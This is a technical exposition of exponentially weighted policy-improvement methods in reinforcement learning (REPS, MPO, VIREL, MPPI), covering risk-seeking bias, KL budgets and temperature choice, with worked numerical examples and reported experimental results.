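Random errors in the proxy reward have the same effect as luck in the environment. Suppose a grader scores one option at exactly 5, and scores another at 4 on average with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3. At η = 2, the second option has a certainty equivalent of 4 + 9/4 = 6.25, so the policy shifts towards the option the grader measures badly. If the noise had the same distribution for both options, it would multiply both average weights by the same factor and leave their ranking unchanged. Even then, the samples the grader happened to overrate would get most of the weight in a small batch.

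Averaging repeated scores reduces the bias toward lucky trajectories only if it is done before exponentiating. Scoring each sample nine times and exponentiating the mean score cuts the noise variance from 9 to 1, which lowers the certainty equivalent from 6.25 to 4.25. Exponentiating each of the nine scores and then averaging the weights estimates the same biased objective more precisely, so the certainty equivalent stays at 6.25.

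The same repair works for luck in the environment. If the algorithm runs an option n times and exponentiates the mean return, the certainty equivalent becomes

η log E[exp((R_1 + … + R_n)/(nη))] = nη log E[exp(R/(nη))],

because the runs are independent. The right-hand side is the certainty equivalent of a single run at temperature nη. At η = 2, the gamble needs seven runs per sample before it falls below the safe option, and ten runs bring it down to 4.6, the value at η = 20. Each update then shifts the odds ten times as far as an update at η = 20, but each sample costs ten times as many runs. Averaging removes only errors that differ from run to run, so a systematic error in the reward survives it.

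### Three places to exponentiate

Whether an algorithm has this bias depends on what it puts in the exponent.

| Quantity in the exponent | Value given to the gamble at η = 2 | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Return of one trajectory | 8.2 | VMBPO; REPS with one run per sample |
| Estimated action value | 4, if the estimate is accurate | MPO; VIREL |
| Return of a plan under a deterministic model | 4 or 0, depending on the model | MPPI |

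Relative entropy policy search (REPS) computes its temperature η from a limit on the KL divergence of each update. In its episodic form, it samples a set of policy parameters, runs the policy and exponentiates the return. Nass and colleagues call REPS "risk-seeking by construction" because η must be positive. When each set of parameters gets only one run, REPS also favours parameters whose return was high because of luck in the environment. Averaging the return over many runs before exponentiating it removes most of this effect.

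PoWER weights episodes by the return itself, but it keeps only the best episodes, which brings back some preference for lucky ones for the same reason that the top-tenth rule does.

An action value Q(s, a) already averages over random outcomes, so exp(Q/η) ranks a safe action above a gamble with a lower expected return at every temperature η. Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) uses these weights, but it has to learn an estimate of Q. If the estimate is too high for some action, the exponential magnifies the error just as it magnifies a lucky return.

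Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) simulates many candidate plans and averages them with exponential weights. With a deterministic model, each plan has only one simulated return, so no plan can get a lucky one. But the model also leaves out risk that matters. If it predicts the most likely outcome, the gamble is worth 0. If it predicts the average outcome of each step, the average return it gives can still be wrong. For example, a plan that drives a car exactly along the edge of a cliff may do well in the model, even though half of all small disturbances would send the car over.

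### Deterministic environments

If the start state and the actions fix the return, then E[exp(R/η)] for a given plan is simply exp(R/η). The exponential is increasing, so the plan with the highest return also has the highest weight, at any temperature. Levine shows the same thing one step at a time. In the exponentiated objective, with η = 1, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))],

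where V(s′) is the corresponding value of the next state s′. One very good possible next state can dominate this expression even if it is unlikely. When only one next state is possible, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, which leaves the usual r(s, a) + V(s′).

*Particle Value Functions* (2017) argues for seeking high returns aggressively in such environments. A success there is rare only because the current policy seldom produces it, and the agent can repeat it exactly. Changing the attitude to risk can also help a gradient method that would otherwise get stuck. In one example, an agent that takes a certain action with probability p has an expected return of 3p²/2 − 2p + 1. Gradient ascent from any p above 2/3 leads to p = 1, where the return is 0.5, although p = 0 gives a return of 1.

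The two objectives can differ even in a deterministic environment, because the policy's own randomness also makes the return vary. Suppose the return is −a² and the policy is Gaussian with mean 3. Increasing its standard deviation from 1 to 2 lowers the expected return from −10 to −13, but at η = 2 it raises the certainty equivalent from −5.2 to −3.4, because the wider policy reaches the good actions near zero more often. Nass and colleagues found the same effect in a similar one-dimensional problem, where the risk-seeking gradient sometimes pointed away from the optimum. They also note that a risk-seeking update can have the benefit of widening exploration, while a risk-averse update always narrowed it in their problem.

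This effect does no lasting harm if the policy can become deterministic, since both objectives are then highest at a = 0. If the algorithm keeps a fixed amount of exploration noise, the noise acts like randomness in the environment, and the exponentiated objective can favour a narrow peak in return over a broad region with a higher average return.

When start states are random, exponential weighting also increases the share of trajectories that began somewhere easy, even though the policy did not choose where they began. An algorithm can avoid crediting the policy for an easy start by normalising the weights separately for each start state.

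### Fixing the dynamics

Levine's repair removes the assumption that the agent can influence chance. It restricts the E-step to distributions of the form

q(τ) = p(s_1) ∏_t q(a_t|s_t) p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t),

which keep the true start states and dynamics. Those factors cancel in KL(q‖p), so for the current policy π the penalised objective becomes

E_q[R − η Σ_t log(q(a_t|s_t)/π(a_t|s_t))].

Working backwards from the last step gives

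Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] and V(s) = η log E_{a∼π}[exp(Q(s, a)/η)].

The expectation over next states is now an ordinary average, and the exponential applies only to the choice of action, which the agent controls. The gamble has Q = 4 and the safe option has Q = 5, so at η = 2 an update from equal probabilities lowers the probability of the gamble to 0.38 and raises the expected return to 4.62.

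Reversing the KL divergence in the M-step gives the same repair. *VIREL* (Fellows, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) attributes the risk-seeking of many EM methods to minimising KL(target‖policy), which reduces the influence of large negative rewards. This diagnosis is correct in the gamble example, where no policy can produce the target's 99% winning rate. Minimising KL(target‖policy) over trajectories gives the gamble a probability of 0.83, while minimising KL(policy‖target) gives 0.38, the same as Levine's repair.

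Fellows and colleagues add that the two orders lead to the same optimal policy if the policy class is rich enough, the optimisation succeeds and the agent observes the full state. The choice between the gamble and the safe option meets all three conditions, but when the weights are exponentials of single returns and η = 2, repeated updates converge to the gamble in one order and to the safe option in the other. Fellows and colleagues also class MPO as risk-seeking, but the argument about lucky trajectories does not apply to it because its weights come from action values.

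*VIREL* also puts a learned action value in the exponent, and it ties the temperature to the error in that value function, so the policy becomes deterministic only as the error approaches zero. This addresses a weakness in the common version of Levine's repair, which replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's actions. In a deterministic example from the paper, one action earns a reward of 1, while another earns nothing and leads to a state with k further choices, all worthless. Choosing at random among them earns an entropy bonus. With a bonus weight of 1 and little discounting of later steps, three worthless choices are enough to make the policy prefer the second action.

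## Bounding each update by KL divergence: relative entropy policy search

A policy update relies on a limited batch of experience, in which some actions look better or worse than they are. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) argued in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* that choosing a new policy purely by its observed return therefore favours biased solutions. For example, if a robot has tried only bad actions in some state, the update will steer it away from that state, even if a good action exists there. Peters and colleagues call this problem optimization bias and cite *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor et al., 2007), which analyses the errors in value estimates computed from a model fitted to limited data.

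Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the robot tries each one once, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in the return. The highest of the ten returns is 1.54 on average. An update that moves all probability to that action appears to gain 1.54 but gains nothing. Averaging nine tries per action would cut the apparent gain to 0.51. After the update, the robot tries only the chosen action, so the next batch gives no new information about the other nine.

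Peters and colleagues proposed REPS as a remedy. It maximises reward while limiting how far the new policy can move from the data, and the user sets this limit as a KL budget ε.

### The constrained problem

The original version of REPS applies to a task that runs indefinitely, where the aim is a high average reward per step. Let p(s, a) be the distribution of states and actions in the data, and let q(s, a) be the distribution that the new policy would produce in the long run. (Peters and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.) REPS chooses q to maximise Σ q(s, a) r(s, a) subject to three constraints:

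- KL(q‖p) ≤ ε
- Σ_{s,a} q(s, a) p(s′|s, a) = Σ_a q(s′, a) for every state s′
- Σ_{s,a} q(s, a) = 1

The first constraint, the KL budget, limits how much the update can favour state-action pairs that are rare in the data and rules out pairs that the data never contain.

The second constraint keeps the state distribution consistent by requiring the policy to enter each state as often as it occupies it. Without this constraint, the solution for the robot arm could put most of its probability on states where the hand is already at the target, and very little on the movements that bring it there. When there are too many states to constrain one by one, Peters and colleagues require only that the averages of chosen state features match. This is faster but approximate, and the result depends heavily on the features.

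The third constraint makes the probabilities sum to 1.

### Where the value function and the temperature come from

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one by giving each constraint a price. Let η be the multiplier of the KL budget, V(s′) the multiplier of the consistency constraint for state s′, and λ the multiplier of the normalisation. Collecting the terms that contain q gives

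L = Σ q(s, a) [δ(s, a) − η log(q(s, a)/p(s, a)) − λ] + ηε + λ,

where

δ(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)|s, a] − V(s).

Setting the derivative with respect to q(s, a) to zero gives δ − η log(q/p) − η − λ = 0. Solving for q and normalising,

q(s, a) = p(s, a) exp(δ(s, a)/η)/Z, where Z = E_p[exp(δ/η)].

This is an exponential tilt of the data, with δ in place of the return. Dividing q(s, a) by its sum over actions gives the new policy. If the data come from the current policy π, the new policy is proportional to π(a|s) exp(δ(s, a)/η).

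V acts as a value function, although the problem was stated without one. The quantity δ adds V for the state an action leads to and subtracts V for the state it starts from. It therefore measures an action relative to the value of its starting state, so an action in a bad state can still get a high weight. If we drop the KL constraint, the same derivation leads to the Bellman equation, the standard equation for optimal values, with λ as the average reward.

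Putting the solution back into L leaves the dual function

g(η, V) = ηε + η log E_p[exp(δ/η)].

REPS minimises g over V and over η > 0. The function is convex, so a standard numerical optimiser can find the minimum. Its derivatives show what the minimum achieves:

- The derivative with respect to η is ε − KL(q‖p), which is zero when the update spends exactly the budget.
- The derivative with respect to V(s′) is the rate at which q enters s′ minus the rate at which q occupies s′, which is zero when the state distribution is consistent.

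In the 2010 printing, the formula for the first derivative has a factor 1/η² that should be 1/η. The later copy of the paper by Peters, Mülling and Altun (2012), also titled *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, has the correct factor.

With sampled data, the algorithm replaces the expectations under p with averages over the batch, and the dynamics model with observed next states. When the same state and action occur together more than once, it averages the observed values of δ before exponentiating. In a continuous space each pair usually occurs only once, so the randomness of the next state enters the exponent and the update again favors lucky outcomes.

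### The episodic form

REPS is simpler when each sample is a whole episode, with return R_i and policy parameters θ_i drawn from a distribution p(θ). There is no state distribution to keep consistent, so V disappears and the dual function has a single variable:

g(η) = ηε + η log[(1/N) Σ_i exp(R_i/η)].

After minimising the dual over η, the algorithm refits p(θ) with the weights exp(R_i/η). The loop is the same as in reward-weighted regression with exponential weights, except that each batch gets its own temperature η.

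For four episodes with returns of 0, 1, 2 and 4 and a budget of 0.5 nats, the minimum is at η ≈ 1.41, and the best episode gets 71% of the weight. At a budget of 0.1, η is 3.40 and the best episode gets 44%.

If the starting situation s varies between episodes, the exponent becomes (R_i − V(s_i))/η. V is the Lagrange multiplier of a constraint that stops the update from changing how often each situation occurs, and it acts as a baseline that removes the advantage of an easy start.

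### A budget removes the reward scale

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the returns of the two actions differ by Δ. A tilt at temperature η gives the better action odds of exp(Δ/η) to 1. With ε = 0.1, REPS has to find the probability x that satisfies

log 2 + x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x) = 0.1.

The solution is x ≈ 0.72, and Δ does not appear in the equation. The odds are then 0.72/0.28 ≈ 2.57, so η = Δ/log 2.57 ≈ 1.06Δ.

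| Gap Δ | Better action at fixed η = 1 | Better action at ε = 0.1 | Temperature at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.106 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.72 | 10.6 |

The same holds for any number of actions. The tilt depends on the returns only through R/η, so multiplying every return by 100 multiplies the computed temperature by 100 and leaves the new policy unchanged. A designer can therefore measure returns in centimetres instead of metres without retuning the algorithm.

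The invariance also has a drawback, because REPS moves the policy all the way to the KL bound however small the differences between actions are. If two actions are equally good but noise makes one look better by 0.001, REPS still raises its probability to 0.72, while a fixed temperature of 1 would leave it at 0.50. The bound limits the damage that optimization bias can do in one update, but a spurious difference still moves the policy as far as a real one. Over many updates, these changes can add up to far more than ε.

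One extreme return can set the temperature for the whole batch. If the best of the four episodes returned 400 instead of 4, it would get practically all the weight at the old temperature of η = 1.41. To keep the update within the budget of 0.5 nats, η has to rise to about 190. The best episode then gets 73% of the weight, hardly more than before, but the other three get about 9% each, so the update no longer uses the differences between them.

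### The trust region implied by a fixed temperature

A fixed temperature also limits the KL divergence of an update if the returns are bounded. Write β = 1/η, and let K(β) = log E_p[exp(βR)]. The first derivative of K is the mean return under the tilted distribution, and the second derivative is the variance of the return under it. The divergence of the tilt from p is

KL(q‖p) = βK′(β) − K(β),

and its derivative with respect to β is βK″(β). The divergence is zero at β = 0, so it equals the integral of t·Var_t(R) from t = 0 to t = β, where Var_t is the variance under the tilt at temperature 1/t. A quantity whose values span a range D has a variance of at most D²/4, so

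KL(q‖p) ≤ (D²/4)(β²/2) = D²/(8η²).

If returns lie between 0 and 10, a temperature of 10 keeps each exact update within 0.125 nats, and a temperature of 5 keeps it within 0.5. To guarantee that each exact update stays within a budget of ε, the user can set η = D/√(8ε). For ε = 0.1 this gives 1.12D, close to the 1.06Δ that REPS computed for two equally likely actions.

The bound is much looser when most returns lie close together. At high temperatures, the divergence is approximately Var(R)/(2η²), where the variance is taken under p. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the range, the actual divergence is about 25 times smaller than the bound. By the same approximation, when ε is small, REPS sets the temperature η to roughly the standard deviation of the returns divided by √(2ε).

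Late in training, as a policy settles and its returns become similar, updates at a fixed temperature shrink. Under a fixed KL budget, the temperature falls instead, which keeps the KL divergence of each update constant until the returns are tied or one sample has nearly all the weight.

### Experiments with REPS

Peters and colleagues first tested the step-based version on three small problems with known solutions. In the first, staying in state 1 earns a reward of 1, staying in state 2 earns 2, and switching brings no benefit. The second is a chain of five states. One action always earns 2 and returns the agent to the start. The other earns nothing until the agent reaches the far end, where it earns 10 at every step. The third problem joins two such chains at their start, one ending in a reward of 5 and the other in 10.

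Peters and colleagues compared REPS with ordinary and natural policy-gradient methods, averaging over 150 learning runs from the same random initial policies. REPS did best on all three problems, and the ordinary gradient method did worst. They had tuned both gradient methods for maximum performance and added momentum, so these were not weak baselines. But the problems were tiny, and the comparison does not show whether REPS improves on the EM methods. They left out PoWER because they considered its applicable version equivalent to episodic REPS. The two can be equivalent only if PoWER uses exponentiated returns at the same temperature, and Peters and colleagues wrote that the relation was "not yet fully understood".

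REPS learned faster than SARSA on the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. SARSA is a standard algorithm that estimates action values from successive steps, and both methods used the same state features. Peters and colleagues attribute the faster learning to how REPS fits the value function and to its multiplication by the previous policy, which removes bad actions sooner. They did not test these two explanations separately.

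The hardest test was simulated table tennis. The robot had a large set of ready-made strokes, and REPS trained the network that selects and combines them for each incoming ball. The reward was 1 for a successful hit and 0 for a miss. When the initial policy hit about 24% of the balls, learning could stall quickly at about 39%. A better initial policy led to success rates of up to about 59%.

So REPS could still converge prematurely, which was one of the problems Peters and colleagues designed it to prevent. The experiment does not identify the cause, but a plausible one is that the budget restricts each update to strokes the current policy already uses. A rarely tried stroke can drop out before the batch contains enough of its hits, even if every update is small.

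### Mirror descent and natural gradients

Peters and colleagues took the idea of limiting KL divergence from earlier work on natural gradients by Kakade (2002) and by Bagnell and Schneider (2003). An ordinary gradient step limits the change in the parameters, but the same change can have very different effects on behaviour. Moving the mean of a Gaussian policy by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats if its standard deviation is 1, and 0.5 nats if its standard deviation is 0.1. For a small parameter change d,

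KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy's distribution is to each parameter. Maximising the improvement gᵀd under a limit on this quantity gives a step in the direction F⁻¹g, the natural gradient. The approximation holds only near the current policy. REPS uses the exact divergence, so its budget does not have to be small for the derivation to hold.

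REPS is also a case of mirror descent, a general optimisation method that penalises each step by a divergence from the previous point. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson describe this connection, which others had found earlier, in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017). In the mirror-descent version, update k + 1 maximises ρ(q) − η KL(q‖q_k), where ρ(q) is the average reward. REPS constrains the KL divergence instead of penalising it. This changes only the step size, which the constraint sets anew at each update.

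The connection gives a convergence guarantee for exact updates. Let q* be the best consistent distribution. Because ρ is linear and the set of consistent distributions is convex, each update satisfies

ρ(q*) − ρ(q_{k+1}) ≤ η [KL(q*‖q_k) − KL(q*‖q_{k+1})].

Adding these inequalities cancels everything on the right except the first and last terms. Since the average reward never falls, after n updates it is within η KL(q*‖q_0)/n of the best achievable average reward. If the starting distribution q_0 gives zero probability to anything that has positive probability under q*, KL(q*‖q_0) is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

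Neu and colleagues distinguish the divergence in REPS, which covers states and actions jointly, from one that compares only the action probabilities in each state. In the two-state problem, the two can change the policy in opposite directions. With zero reward for switching, an initial policy that chooses at random, and η = 1, the joint divergence lowers the probability of switching from state 1 to the better state 2 from 0.50 to 0.27. The average reward still rises from 0.75 to 1.45, because the policy now stays in state 2 with probability 0.88. In the long run, the policy must switch equally often in each direction, and neither switch earns a reward, so the update makes both rarer. The per-state divergence instead raises the probability of switching from state 1 to state 2 to 0.64. The REPS update therefore makes the policy worse for an agent that starts in state 1 and has only a few steps.

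Neu and colleagues also tested how penalty strength affects several relatives of REPS, though not REPS itself. They used a grid world with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, where the largest reward was the hardest to reach and the agent had to learn the dynamics as it went. They ran each setting 20 times. With a very strong penalty, no algorithm reached even the reward of 50. With a very weak one, all of them settled on the reward of 50 too early to find the larger one. The algorithms found the path to 200 only with intermediate penalties, and only in some runs. An algorithm that kept both its reference policy and its penalty fixed never found it.

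### Solving the dual approximately

The convergence argument assumes that each update minimises the dual exactly, but a numerical solver stops near the minimum. *Near Optimal Policy Optimization via REPS* (Pacchiano, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that the resulting policy is still nearly optimal, under conditions on the data. The proof uses the size of the dual's gradient. For fixed η, the gradient measures how badly the candidate q violates the consistency constraint, so if the gradient is small, q is close to a distribution that some policy can produce.

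They treat a single REPS problem with a fixed temperature, finitely many states and actions, and discounted rewards. If the dynamics are known, an accelerated gradient method reaches a policy within α of the optimum in a number of steps that grows as 1/α². If the algorithm has only sampled transitions, their bound on the number of samples grows as 1/α⁸. Halving α therefore multiplies the number of steps by 4 and the bound on samples by 256. Learning from samples is harder because the expectation over next states sits inside an exponential, which makes a plug-in estimate of the gradient biased.

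These are upper limits, and the algorithm may do better in practice. Pacchiano and colleagues note that other methods achieve 1/α with known dynamics, and they leave open whether gradient methods on the REPS dual can match this. The analysis also makes two demanding assumptions, that the data contain every action in every state with at least some minimum probability and that every policy visits every state. The table-tennis robot depended on a good starting policy and probably did not come close to meeting the first assumption.

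### When the budget is too large for the batch

Peters and colleagues warn that "excessively large values" of ε "can destroy the policy", and that the right value depends on the problem and the number of samples. This is because, in the sampled dual, the algorithm can measure KL divergence only between the weights and the uniform distribution over the N samples. That divergence is at most log N, which it reaches when one sample has all the weight. If ε is larger than log N, the constraint never binds, so the temperature falls to zero and REPS copies the best sample. The limit is 1.39 nats for four samples and 4.6 nats for 100.

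Problems begin well below the limit. Suppose a standard Gaussian policy produces the actions −1, −0.3, 0.4 and 1.2, with returns of 0, 1, 2 and 4:

| Budget ε | Temperature | Effective sample size | Refitted standard deviation | KL(refitted‖old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.40 | 3.3 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.9 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 1.2 | 0.59 | 1.1 | 0.19 | 1.84 |
| 1.39 or more | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

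An unweighted refit would already give a standard deviation of 0.82, so a budget of 0.1 hardly narrows the policy further. At a budget of 1.2, the policy loses most of its exploration on the evidence of about one sample. It also moves by 1.84 nats, which exceeds the budget because the budget applies to the weights on the samples, and the refit can move the policy further. MPO therefore adds a second KL constraint on the fitted policy.

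Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control Using Trust Regions*, measured how the KL budget affects a planner that draws sequences of control inputs from a Gaussian, simulates their costs J = −R, and refits the Gaussian with weights from the REPS dual. On a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright, with 100 samples and five refits per control step, a budget of 2 nats gave the lowest cost. Larger budgets could do worse. Smaller ones needed more refits but could give better results when there was time for many. At 2 nats, the effective sample size is at most 100 exp(−2) ≈ 14.

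Even a moderate budget does not prevent the distribution from collapsing over many updates. Halving the standard deviation of a one-dimensional Gaussian gives a KL divergence of only 0.32 nats, and a budget of 2 nats allows a twelvefold reduction in a single update. Walker and colleagues therefore add an optional lower limit on the entropy of q. With multiplier α for this limit, the solution becomes

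q ∝ p^{η/(η+α)} exp(R/(η + α)).

The exponent on p is less than 1 whenever α is positive, which flattens the old distribution before the returns reweight it. In a two-dimensional example that started far from the optimum and ran for 100 refits, the planner reached the optimum with the entropy limit but collapsed early without it. The limit made little difference in the main comparisons, which used at most ten refits.

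Walker and colleagues also compared the budget with a common alternative that adjusts the temperature by a rule of thumb and smooths successive refits. Across 100 runs per setting, the budget mostly gave lower costs with 100 samples or fewer. On a task where a truck must reverse a trailer into position, three refits with the budget did better than ten with the alternative. Solving the dual added roughly 20% to the computing time. They chose the budget of 2 nats from the sweep on the cart-and-pole task, which may make the results on that task look better than they should, but they used the same value for the truck task.

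*Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss* (van Hoof, Neumann and Peters, 2017) gives a similar reason for limiting KL divergence when the value function is approximate. Greedily maximising such a function can make the policy oscillate or converge poorly, because each update moves the policy fully towards the actions with the highest current value estimates.

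## Separating the improved action distribution from the learned policy: MPO

REPS limits how far the weighted samples can move from the data, but the policy fitted to them can move further. REPS also needs a real trial for every action it weights. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced MPO in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*. MPO puts a second KL limit on the fitted policy and learns a function that can score actions the robot never tried.

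MPO was designed to combine the strengths of two families of algorithms. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) were robust, but they learned only from the current policy's trials and so needed a great many. Algorithms such as deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) reused old trials but were difficult to tune.

### Learning action values from old trials

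MPO stores its trajectories in a replay buffer and trains a neural network on them to estimate the current policy's action values Q(s, a). A reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, with γ = 0.99 in the experiments.

The stored trajectories come from older policies, so their later rewards partly reflect actions that the current policy π would no longer take. MPO corrects for this with an existing method called Retrace. Let b(a|s) be the probability with which the older policy took the stored action. The training target for Q(s_t, a_t) is

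Q(s_t, a_t) + Σ_{j≥t} γ^{j−t} (c_{t+1} ⋯ c_j) δ_j, where c_k = min(1, π(a_k|s_k)/b(a_k|s_k)).

Here δ_j is the difference between the one-step target, r_j + γE_π[Q(s_{j+1}, a)], and the existing estimate, Q(s_j, a_j). If the current policy is half as likely as the old one to take each stored action, the discounted error from three steps later is multiplied by 1/8.

### The E-step: weighting sampled actions

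For each state in a batch from the buffer, MPO samples several actions from the current policy π_i and scores them with Q. It then looks for the action distribution q(a|s) that maximises the average of Q, subject to

E_s[KL(q(·|s)‖π_i(·|s))] ≤ ε.

The solution is an exponential tilt in each state,

q(a|s) ∝ π_i(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/η),

and the temperature η minimises the dual function

g(η) = ηε + η E_s[log E_{a∼π_i} exp(Q(s, a)/η)].

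The actions are already sampled from π_i, so the weight of each one is exp(Q/η) divided by the sum of exp(Q/η) over all actions sampled for the same state.

MPO leaves the states in the buffer as they are and changes only the action probabilities, so unlike REPS, it needs no constraint to keep the states consistent. It can also compare 20 actions in the same state without running the robot again. The weights sum to 1 within each state, so every state counts equally in the fit, unlike in reward-weighted regression.

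In exchange, MPO solves the problem only partially. Q measures the return when the agent takes one action from q and then goes back to π_i, so each E-step optimises only a one-step change. If Q is exact, this is still enough for improvement, because the tilt raises the average of Q in every state. By the policy improvement theorem, following q everywhere then gives a return at least as high as following π_i. For the full loop, Abdolmaleki and colleagues prove that a KL-penalised return never falls, provided Q is exact and each M-step is a sufficiently small gradient step.

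### One budget for all states

The budget ε limits the KL divergence averaged over states, and all states share one temperature. A state where Q differs greatly between actions therefore uses more of the budget than a state where the differences are small, whether or not the differences are real.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in each of ten states, and the true values of the actions differ by 1 in every state. With ε = 0.1 and an accurate Q, every state gets the same update as in the REPS example, with a temperature of 1.06 and a probability of 0.72 for the better action. Now let Q overestimate the worse action in one state, so that it appears better by 10. The temperature rises to 1.81. In that state, the worse action's probability rises to 0.996, which uses a KL divergence of 0.67 nats, two thirds of the total allowed across the ten states. In the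 other nine states, the better action's probability reaches only 0.63.

One error causes a large wrong change in one state and slows learning in the others. With 20 sampled actions per state, the weights in a single state can reach a divergence of log 20 ≈ 3.0 nats, or 30 times the average limit. A separate temperature for each state would prevent this, but it would also force an update of the same size even in states where all actions are equally good.

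### The M-step: fitting the policy under a second limit

The M-step trains the policy network to maximise the weighted log-likelihood

E_s[Σ_a q(a|s) log π_θ(a|s)],

subject to

E_s[KL(π_i(·|s)‖π_θ(·|s))] ≤ ε_π.

The second limit comes from the maximum a posteriori estimation in MPO's name, which adds a prior to maximum likelihood. MPO uses a Gaussian prior over the parameters, centred on their current values and scaled by the Fisher information matrix. For small parameter changes, the log of this prior is proportional to −KL(π_i‖π_θ). Abdolmaleki and colleagues then replace this penalty with a hard limit, as they do in the E-step.

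The second limit constrains the policy's whole action distribution in each sampled state. A tighter E-step budget would not replace it, because that budget restricts only the weights on the sampled actions, while fitting the neural network can also change the policy for actions and states outside the batch.

The two limits have their arguments in opposite orders. The E-step has the new distribution first, in KL(q‖π_i), and the M-step has it second, in KL(π_i‖π_θ). For a one-dimensional Gaussian policy with an old standard deviation of 1 and an unchanged mean, this makes a large difference when the policy narrows:

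| New standard deviation | KL(new‖old) | KL(old‖new) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 47.2 |

The M-step order averages over the old policy's actions, so it penalises a new policy that has almost stopped taking some of them, and it penalises narrowing more than widening. A limit of 2 nats lets the policy narrow by a factor of twelve in the E-step order but only 2.6 in the M-step order. Abdolmaleki and colleagues credit the M-step order with reducing the policy's tendency to lose entropy.

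For very small changes, however, the two argument orders agree, as the row for 0.99 shows. MPO's covariance limits are so tight that their size matters far more than the order. In *V-MPO*, Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) accordingly call the order an empirical choice.

The M-step limit on KL(old‖new) keeps existing behaviour from disappearing, but it only lightly penalizes adding actions that were very unlikely under the old policy. If a policy moves half its probability onto an action it previously took once in a billion times, KL(old‖new) is only 0.69 nats, while KL(new‖old) is 9.7 nats. The E-step makes such a jump unlikely because it can only weight actions sampled from the current policy.

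### Separate limits for the mean and the covariance

For Gaussian policies over n action dimensions, the M-step divergence splits into a part that depends on the change in the mean μ and a part that depends only on the covariance Σ:

½(μ − μ_i)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − μ_i) + ½[tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_i) − n + log(|Σ|/|Σ_i|)].

(The appendix of the MPO paper has the labels of the two parts the wrong way round.) MPO limits each part separately, so that the mean can move quickly while exploration shrinks slowly. In a follow-up from December of the same year, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration*, tightened both limits:

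| Setting | MPO | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| E-step budget ε | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Limit on the mean | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Limit on the covariance | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Largest shift of the mean, in standard deviations | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Largest change in the standard deviation | 1% | 0.3% |

The last two rows follow from the limits for a single action dimension, assuming the policy changes by the same amount in every state. At these rates, halving the standard deviation takes at least 69 policy updates in MPO and about 220 in the follow-up.

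Small steps can add up to a large movement. With a divergence limit of 0.0005 nats per update and a constant standard deviation, 100 updates in the same direction move the mean by 3.2 standard deviations, a divergence of 5 nats from the reference policy. This is 100 times the sum of the individual divergences, because the total grows with the square of the number of updates.

The follow-up limits changes to the mean because a learned Q has errors, and the limit reduces how far the policy can exploit them. When the true objective is available, an algorithm can exploit it fully. Abdolmaleki and colleagues therefore set the limit to 5 on test functions with exact values, which left the mean effectively free, and made it 10,000 times tighter on control tasks with a learned Q.

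Even with these limits, weighted maximum likelihood can shrink a Gaussian's variance before its mean reaches the best action, because the fit concentrates on the best actions in the sample, which may all be far from the optimum. The follow-up paper therefore fits the mean using the old covariance, and the covariance using the old mean.

Suppose the policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Q(a) = −(a − 3)²/2 with η = 1. The tilted distribution then has mean 1.5 and variance 0.5. An ordinary fit copies both, so the standard deviation falls to 0.71 although the mean is only halfway to the optimum. The separate covariance fit measures spread around the old mean, so the variance becomes 0.5 + 1.5² = 2.75 and the standard deviation rises to 1.66. If the policy instead started with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, both methods would give 0.71. The KL limits would make all of these changes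 smaller. In tests on two ten-dimensional functions, the separate fits first widened the policy and then narrowed it around the optimum, while the ordinary fit converged too early.

### The complete loop

One round of MPO runs as follows:

1. Run the current policy and add its trajectories to the replay buffer.
2. Draw a batch of stored transitions, and sample several new actions from the current policy for each stored state.
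3. Take a gradient step that brings Q closer to the Retrace targets.
4. Take a gradient step on η that lowers the dual function.
5. Compute the weights exp(Q/η), normalised within each state.
6. Take a gradient step that raises the weighted log-likelihood minus penalties for the change in mean and in covariance. Adjust the two penalty strengths, raising a penalty if the policy exceeds its limit and lowering it otherwise.
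7. After 1,000 repetitions of steps 2 to 6, make the trained policy the new current policy, copy the Q network for use in the next targets, and start again.

The KL limits are measured from the policy copied at the start of the round. They hold only approximately, because the temperature and the penalties adjust by small gradient steps. For example, if the spread of Q suddenly grows, the E-step can exceed its limit until η has risen enough.

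### Results from 2018

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MPO on 18 simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which range from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. They ran each task with ten random seeds and the same optimisation settings throughout. On average, MPO needed fewer than 1,000 trajectories, or about a million time steps, to reach its best performance. PPO was about ten times slower on several tasks.

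They also removed parts of the algorithm on three tasks, a two-link pendulum, a hopper and a two-legged walker:

- Replacing the weighted samples with a Gaussian network trained directly on the E-step objective lowered final performance slightly and slowed learning. Abdolmaleki and colleagues put the slowdown down to the tighter KL limit that this version needed.
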